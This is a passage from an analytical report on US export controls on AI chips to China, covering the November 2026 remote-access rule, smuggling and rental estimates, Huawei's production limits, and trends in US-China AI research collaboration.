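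The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) The rule attaches a new licence requirement to the chips themselves rather than declaring remote access to be an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding questions. The bureau will review applications case by case.

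"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or far fewer newer chips. A Malaysian operator could therefore rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit, but not 1,000. By the rough calculation in the first section, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to train a model of the largest size, so the limit rules out frontier training but still allows smaller experiments and the running of finished models.

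An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that work as a single network. But a Chinese company might stay under it by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering customers' requests. The requirement also applies only if there is an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States.

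The controls exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. This matters to Chinese retail and social media companies with large businesses abroad. The exemption could be hard to police, since a company could use the same chips to train a language model.

The rule's effect on chips already abroad depends on when the data centre began serving Chinese customers. If it starts after the rule's publication, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if someone else originally imported the chips. If it was already providing significant compute before publication, it must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date of 19 November 2026, so by 17 February 2027, to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period applies only to existing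 data-centre services, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

Operators may well challenge the treatment of existing services, because they signed their contracts when BIS's opinions put remote access outside the controls. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". The penalty in the 90-day provision is restrictions on an operator's future supply of chips, which would be serious for a company that needs to replace its hardware every few years, but the provision doesn't specify what the restrictions would be.

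The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An exporter can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not a Malaysian competitor's. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

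The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is an AI chip. The change applies to designers in places where AI chips need a licence, and it can also depend on where the designer's parent company is headquartered. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries when they have their chips made in third countries. For instance, a Chinese-owned design firm based in Singapore would find it harder to get TSMC to accept its work based on a transistor count.

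Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters. This settles whether the Diffusion Rule was still law. It also restores the older licence requirements for several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Like the Diffusion Rule, the new rule restricts third countries in order to limit China, but it names five high-risk countries instead of capping chip exports to most of the world.

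The official reason for the rule is that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and judge the applications.

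### Megaspeed and the bills in Congress

On 23 November 2026, a week after releasing the rule, BIS announced that it was adding seven data-centre companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

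The listing is stricter than the data-centre rule. It covers every item under American export law, in any quantity, and BIS will deny applications by default. BIS also needs less evidence for a listing than a prosecution would require. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't assert that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations continue.

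BIS listed Megaspeed late. American officials had opened their investigation in 2024, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS acted. So the listing probably affects mainly other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers, which Nvidia's decision didn't bind. The listing also followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former head. Huang resigned and then returned to the job hours before BIS published the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

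All of these controls are regulations, which an administration can loosen as easily as it tightened them. Some members of Congress want to put limits into law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, mentioned a bill still pending in the Senate in mid-November. Supporters of tighter controls have also turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China, but the final law left it out. As of 3 December 2026, Congress was again considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill but had not enacted them. Supporters of the controls were waiting for the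 president's agreement, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

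## Have the controls kept China short of computing power?

The controls have kept China short of computing power, although smuggling and renting have softened the effect. Around the start of 2026, Chinese companies could probably use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips they rented abroad, while the United States had about 14 million. The gap has probably grown since. China makes more AI chips every year, but a shortage of advanced memory limits production, and Beijing has turned down some American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

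### Counting China's chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up China's chips from every source. It rates each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company accounts |
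| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments and press investigations |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, tenders |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. A reader then pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. But it's unclear whether the official number includes smuggled chips, and both ChinaTalk estimates have wide margins of error.

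The compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, depends on what each side's total includes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is therefore about 7x by location, but it falls to about 5x if China's total includes the chips it rents abroad. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are slow. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the American share would be about 14 million. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), adds that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

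Chinese companies bought chips legally in waves, each ended by a new American rule. Before October 2022 they bought about 198,000 A100s, which together have the computing power of 62,000 H100s. Over the next year they bought about 237,000 of the modified A800s and H800s (155,000 H100-equivalents), and then about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025 (224,000 H100-equivalents). Counting in H100-equivalents undervalues the H20 for inference.

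For at least the next year, legal sales largely stopped. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together they could have bought about 750,000, with more computing power than all the chips China had legally bought before. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that they had bought none by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese authorities objected. In late November, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a story in the state-run *Global Times*, described a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

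### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power inside the country. The estimate combines two methods, one based on estimating how many chips leave the legal supply chain and the other on estimating how many are on sale in China.

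For its supply-side estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia servers, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's data centres hold about 50,000 fewer chips than the company imported. Epoch AI discounted the total for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. For its market-side estimate, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely volume each sold and got about 700,000.

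The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. Even the large cases are uncertain, since the Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

In November 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a larger figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The firm tracks AI chips from factory to destination, and finds that many more leave the producing countries than turn up in data centres outside China. It sells its full tracking model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

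Gigawatts are hard to compare with chip counts because chips differ in power use and speed. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip. Sastry and colleagues' cluster figure implies 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so 1.5 gigawatts could power 1.2 million H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.5 times as many calculations for perhaps 1.4 times the power, so B200s using the same electricity could match about 2.1 million H100s.

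SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers most of an additional year, and smuggling seems to have grown. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found signs of smuggling in trade statistics. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a machine with eight top AI chips.

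Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents if they were B200s. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.2 million, the low end of what 1.5 gigawatts could power. The two firms may therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

Investigators can document only a small part of this trade shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million and says the true figures are almost certainly higher.

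### Rented chips

Renting is probably China's largest source of compute, and the least well measured. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range seems implausible because it would be nearly half of the world's AI compute, but cloud companies don't publish the data that would rule it out.

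Individual deals can be small. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used a data centre in Jakarta to get legal access to chips it could not have imported. A deal of that size would now be well over the limit in the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses most licences under that rule, Chinese companies could lose a third of their compute. Some suppliers are acting before BIS decides. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

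### What limits Chinese chipmaking

Huawei has made about three-quarters of China's domestic AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

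Lithography is part of the problem. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to draw its finest patterns by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030.

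Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is about

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 26% of dies would work at 6.65 square centimetres, the size used in Huawei's 2025 flagship. At 4 square centimetres, about 45% would work. Huawei cut its dies to about 4 square centimetres for the Ascend 950, probably for this reason. It gets more working dies from each wafer, but each die has less room for transistors.

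The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory. Before the United States restricted it in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled stacks, and 750,000 will use a slower type of memory.

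China's memory makers are expanding quickly, so this shortage should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Nvidia's overall advantage in computing power, the product of these two ratios, therefore falls only from about 200 times to about 100. With only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. If China's memory industry grows much faster than most analysts expect, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

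Huawei is trying to catch up while the global supply of AI computing power grows quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A country has to increase its purchases and production at that rate to keep its share.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia gets the computing power of 81,000 H100s from 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 for a real H100. China's large electricity supply makes this less of a problem.

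### Beijing's response

Since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying American chips that can legally be sold to them. After Washington agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, Chinese officials told AI companies not to buy the chips, citing security. They then blocked the H200. According to Fudan University's account, Washington's conditions made Beijing more reluctant, because Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States for testing. Beijing also didn't want Washington to take a share of the revenue.

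Brookings thinks the policy's main motive is industrial. It compares the policy with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which Beijing kept out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese network, UnionPay, became good enough to compete. Merchants put up with worse service in the meantime. Chinese AI companies are now in a similar position and would buy more Nvidia chips if they could.

The state is also spending heavily. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a national venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and similar fields, and many provincial funds. It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI chipmakers. According to Fudan University, Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity rose by about 10% in the year to September 2026,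 but that total includes many simpler chips for phones, cars and appliances.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and some foreign factories soon ran short of magnets. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of Nvidia's H20 sales that summer to the rare earth talks. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, including on rare earths used to make advanced chips, but suspended them the next month after a deal with Washington. Beijing has therefore used rare earths to win concessions on chips, though it then refused the chips.

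### Two scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, models how American policy could change the compute gap between the United States and China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, so a chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents would seem to be counted in both totals.

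Rhodium Group ran a transactional scenario and a strict scenario, each with weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

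| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Export policy matters most for China's computing power in 2027, because Chinese factories can't expand much by then. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters more. Under strict enforcement, Chinese companies would have 6% as much compute as the United States if production stays weak, and 20% if it grows strongly.

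Rhodium Group thinks neither policy will work unless Washington stops the smuggling and unregulated renting of chips. If Chinese companies can get chips that way, they have less reason to accept American terms. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

### Does denial preserve a lead or speed self-reliance?

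Supporters of strict controls argue that China makes so few AI chips that American sales would change the balance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China's own yearly output until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage to between 1.2x and 6.7x. The result depends on how many chips China would buy and how widely developers adopt 4-bit calculation, which Nvidia's newer chips can do but the H200 can't.

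Anthropic is the most prominent frontier lab on this side. Its case rests partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors with less and less human work. If that process is close and moves quickly, a lead of even a few months could be decisive. Anthropic also argues that the United States can slow its development for safety only if China slows too. It also has a commercial interest, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and needs scarce chips that might otherwise go to China.

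Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, expects recursive self-improvement to be a normal step in AI development. He argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance when it could stay dependent on American compute. Nvidia would also profit from selling more chips to China, whose share of its revenue has reportedly dropped from more than 20% to about 5%. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) describes, in *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls*, how Huang spent years courting governments to keep selling in China.

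Brookings takes a third position, arguing that the United States has already lost the Chinese market and should avoid driving away customers elsewhere with further controls. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, gives Brookings unrestricted funding, though Brookings says donors don't influence its findings. Brookings also calls the reported use of offshore chips marginal, which is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that over a third of Chinese compute is rented.

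Chinese companies are divided too. Huawei gains from the American controls because they remove its strongest competitor. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would rather not depend on Huawei for chips, since it competes with them in cloud computing.

Huang's claim that sales would keep Chinese chip production weak and denial would make it strong can be tested roughly with Rhodium Group's numbers. If he is right, the gap in 2030 would be 5x under either policy, but strict enforcement would have produced a much larger lead in 2027. Sales would therefore need another justification, such as the revenue, the effects after 2030, or Washington's ability to cut off compute that China rents from American companies, which could be valuable but would shrink each time Washington used it.

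There is fairly good evidence that the controls have at least made China more motivated to become self-reliant. Huawei turned to Chinese suppliers after it lost access to American technology, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. The controls also push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and their complaints help Huawei improve its software. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

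But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and motivation alone isn't enough to build one. The controls on lithography machines and memory have made it harder for China to produce AI chips, and so far this seems to have mattered more than the extra motivation the controls created. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is also a problem for Huang's argument, because sales can't create dependence if the Chinese government won't allow them. Huang could fairly reply that Washington caused the refusal by banning the H20 after Chinese companies had come to rely on it.

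CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China might already lead in AI if there were no controls. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek complaining that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." But DeepSeek grew out of a wealthy hedge fund, and other Chinese developers may have less to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without the controls, American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones.

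Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the controls' effect. If China still accounted for 20% of those sales and bought the same chips as everyone else, it would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is probably too high, because American demand has grown so fast that China's share would have fallen even without the controls. But even half that number would nearly double the compute Chinese companies had at the start of the year.

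## How much do American and Chinese researchers still work together?

American and Chinese researchers still write thousands of AI papers together each year, more than researchers in any other two countries. But these joint papers probably make up a shrinking share of AI research, and there are fewer of them than we would expect from the amount of international work each country's researchers do. People who argue that collaboration persists and people who argue that the countries are drifting apart can both be right, because the first group usually counts papers and the second usually looks at the share or at how the count compares with the expected number.

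### The number of joint papers

A joint paper has at least one author at an American institution and at least one at a Chinese institution. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory keeps one of the main counts of these papers. According to its *Documentation*, a paper by researchers at New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once each for US-China, US-Britain and China-Britain collaboration. Adding a Harvard author wouldn't change these counts.

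In January 2025, The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* used this data to report that researchers in the US and China had written more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade. Britain was a distant second among China's partners, and Australia was third.

The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers grew quickly in the 2010s, but growth then slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's 2023 AI Index, which found that the number roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. The Emerging Technology Observatory put growth that year at about 3%, which it found striking because US-China collaboration across all fields was declining.

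Newer totals are scarce. Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts each country's papers but not joint ones, and Georgetown's data are incomplete for recent years because papers take time to reach the databases. The best recent evidence comes from a single conference, NeurIPS. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight used a script written by OpenAI's coding model to search the author lists of NeurIPS papers for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many results as he could by hand. The script found 134 joint papers in 2024 and 141 in 2025.

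### Their share of all papers

The conference accepted 4,497 papers in 2024 and 5,290 in 2025, an increase of 18%. Joint papers increased by only 5%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Keeping the share constant would have required about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than the conference accepted.

That shortfall is too small to be good evidence of a trend. A count of around 140 can easily change by a dozen from year to year by chance, and a script that looks for institution names will probably miss or misclassify a few. WIRED described the level of collaboration as fairly constant, which seems right for those two years.

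The evidence for a longer decline is better. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. According to The Wire China, she found that the share of joint US-China publications has been declining in recent years and that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. That peak probably refers to the share, since Stanford's count of joint AI papers was still rising in 2021, but Zhang used a different database, in which the number of papers may have peaked too. Growth rates also suggest a falling share. Joint papers grew by 2% or 3% in 2021, while the world's AI publications grew by an average of about 9% a year between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

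The share of papers written jointly can fall without anyone ending a collaboration. For example, a Chinese department might write 100 papers a year, 20 of them with American co-authors. If it hires more staff and then writes 200 a year, 25 of them with Americans, it has more joint papers than before, but their share has dropped from 20% to 12.5%.

*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2022, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined. Engineering, which has obvious military uses, had the smallest drop, at 2.7 percentage points, and psychology had the largest, at 17.3. If governments had caused the decline by targeting sensitive fields, we would expect roughly the reverse. *The Securitization of Science* therefore attributes much of the decline to the growth of research within China.

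That explanation is plausible, since the pandemic kept scientists in every field from travelling. But politics could also have contributed, because visa problems or a general fear of coming under suspicion could have affected psychologists as much as engineers. The pattern is mainly evidence against the idea that restrictions aimed at particular technologies caused most of the decline.

### Joint papers compared with chance

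Neither the number nor the share of joint papers measures how much two countries work together relative to their size. In 2021, for example, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, while Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so the link with France was much more important to Tunisia.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) measured how far co-authorship between each pair of countries departs from what chance would predict. They collected nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, they built a network of countries, weighting the link between each pair by the number of papers their researchers wrote together. They then compared each year's network with 500 random networks generated for that year.

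The random networks have to resemble the real one in some ways for the comparison to be meaningful, so Gallo and colleagues required each country to keep, on average, the same number of partner countries and the same total number of international collaborations. They left everything else as random as possible. This is called a maximum-entropy model (entropy is a measure of randomness), and it is meant to avoid assumptions about who prefers to work with whom.

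A simplified example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that researchers around the world write 10,000 international papers in a year, each with authors in exactly two countries. The papers then have 20,000 places for countries to fill. Country A fills 4,000 of them, country B fills another 4,000, and many small countries fill the rest. Each of A's papers needs a partner from the 16,000 places that A doesn't fill. B has a quarter of those, so by chance B should be the partner on a quarter of A's papers:

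expected joint papers = 4,000 × (4,000 / 16,000) = 1,000

Suppose A and B actually write 900 papers together, and ten years later all the international totals have doubled but joint papers have risen only to 1,500.

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, including domestic ones | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| International papers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| International papers involving A | 4,000 | 8,000 |
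| International papers involving B | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Joint papers by A and B | 900 | 1,500 |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers | 1.8% | 1.25% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The two countries write two-thirds more papers together than they used to, and yet they have drifted apart by both of the other measures.

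Gallo and colleagues express the gap as a z-score:

z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of joint papers typically varies between the random networks. A positive z means that two countries work together more than expected by chance, and a negative z means that they work together less.

The direction in which a z-score moves is more informative than its size. The model keeps each country's total the same only on average, so a country can be far more active in one random network than in another. Under the model's formula, the standard deviation for a pair with a high expected number is about as large as the expected number itself. In the example, z would be about −0.1 in the first year and −0.25 ten years later, and it couldn't fall much below −1 even if A and B stopped working together entirely. When Gallo and colleagues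 corrected for the extra variation, the gap between the United States and China became more significant. A different model, which holds each country's total fixed in every random network, also supported their findings.

The real data look much like the example. Researchers in China and the United States have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number rose steadily. But the expected number was higher and rose faster, so z fell between 2000 and 2021. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

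Gallo and colleagues also looked for unusually strong ties, meaning pairs of countries whose z averaged above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had such ties with 46 countries. China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or long-time partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. The United States and China had no such tie with each other. Britain and Germany, the next largest producers of AI research, moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore and South Korea did the opposite. France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved closer to both.

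Unlike the share of all papers, this score counts only international papers, so it doesn't fall simply because Chinese researchers write more papers with one another.

One weakness is that the expected number does not account for distance, although people work more with colleagues nearby, and the United States and China are far apart. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 million papers in all fields and found that distance held back international collaboration about 30% more strongly in 2022 than in 2000. That trend alone would have widened the gap that Gallo and colleagues measured. But Wu and colleagues also estimated how much countries prefer to work with each other after adjusting for distance and for how much each city collaborates in general. The preference between the United States and China was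 close to zero throughout and has fallen since 2015, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

Most of the largest producers of AI research are drifting apart, including those within Europe. Large countries have many specialists at home and attract partners from smaller countries, which often have to look abroad for expertise. Some of the gap between China and the United States would therefore probably have appeared even if the two governments had been on good terms. But size can't explain all of it, since Britain and Germany are also large producers and both moved closer to the United States.

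The timing also suggests that political tension did not start the separation, though it may have sped it up. The gap began to widen in the 2000s, long before the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018, which investigated many scientists of Chinese descent, and the chip controls of 2022.

### What the counts miss

These counts, like the national totals, are based on where researchers work. A paper written only by a Chinese student and an American professor at Stanford therefore doesn't count as a US-China collaboration. Their later papers would count if one of them moved to China, for instance if the student took a job at Tsinghua. A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and advisers often keep working together after the student has left. Ties between Chinese and American researchers inside the United States are probably more extensive than those across the Pacific. The Carnegie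 Endowment cites studies of top AI papers that found researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States did.

Counting joint papers by author affiliation can also exaggerate collaboration. A paper by a professor with posts in both countries can count as joint even if the professor had no foreign co-author. Microsoft has a large laboratory in Beijing, so a paper by its researchers there and in Washington State may count as international even though they all work for the same American company.

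The choice of conference matters too. Li and colleagues studied 13 leading AI conferences. From 2020 to 2024, work between China and the United States made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration at them, more than any other pair. The figure was about 15% in research on web search and information retrieval, but only about 8% in machine learning, the category that includes NeurIPS. WIRED's 3% may therefore be lower than a count at other conferences would be. (It is also a share of all papers, while Li and colleagues give shares of international work only.)

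Li and colleagues found that international collaboration in machine learning dropped sharply after 2020, to about 5% of all pairs of co-authors, and they suspect that worsening US-China relations caused the drop. But it may instead reflect missing data. In the same dataset, the share of machine-learning papers with company partners also dropped sharply, to 11%, and a list of the most-cited papers gives no institution for several famous papers' lead authors. If the database lacks affiliations for many recent papers, both kinds of collaboration would seem to collapse at once. Li and colleagues take their citation data from OpenAlex, whose missing affiliations lower Stanford HAI's national shares. Gallo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also rely on OpenAlex, so their results could share some of its errors.

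The biggest gap in the evidence is in recent years. Gallo and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Wu and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared and the chip controls began, so neither can show whether the controls affected joint research. The NeurIPS counts are more recent but cover only two years, and the 2026 count may be unusual because Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott after a dispute over sanctioned institutions.

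Researchers often have a gloomier impression of collaboration than counts of joint papers would suggest. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Yet WIRED found 141 joint papers at that year's conference. Both could be accurate, because the papers may come from partnerships that began years ago, while Ren may be noticing how few new partnerships are starting. If so, the number of joint papers will fall later.

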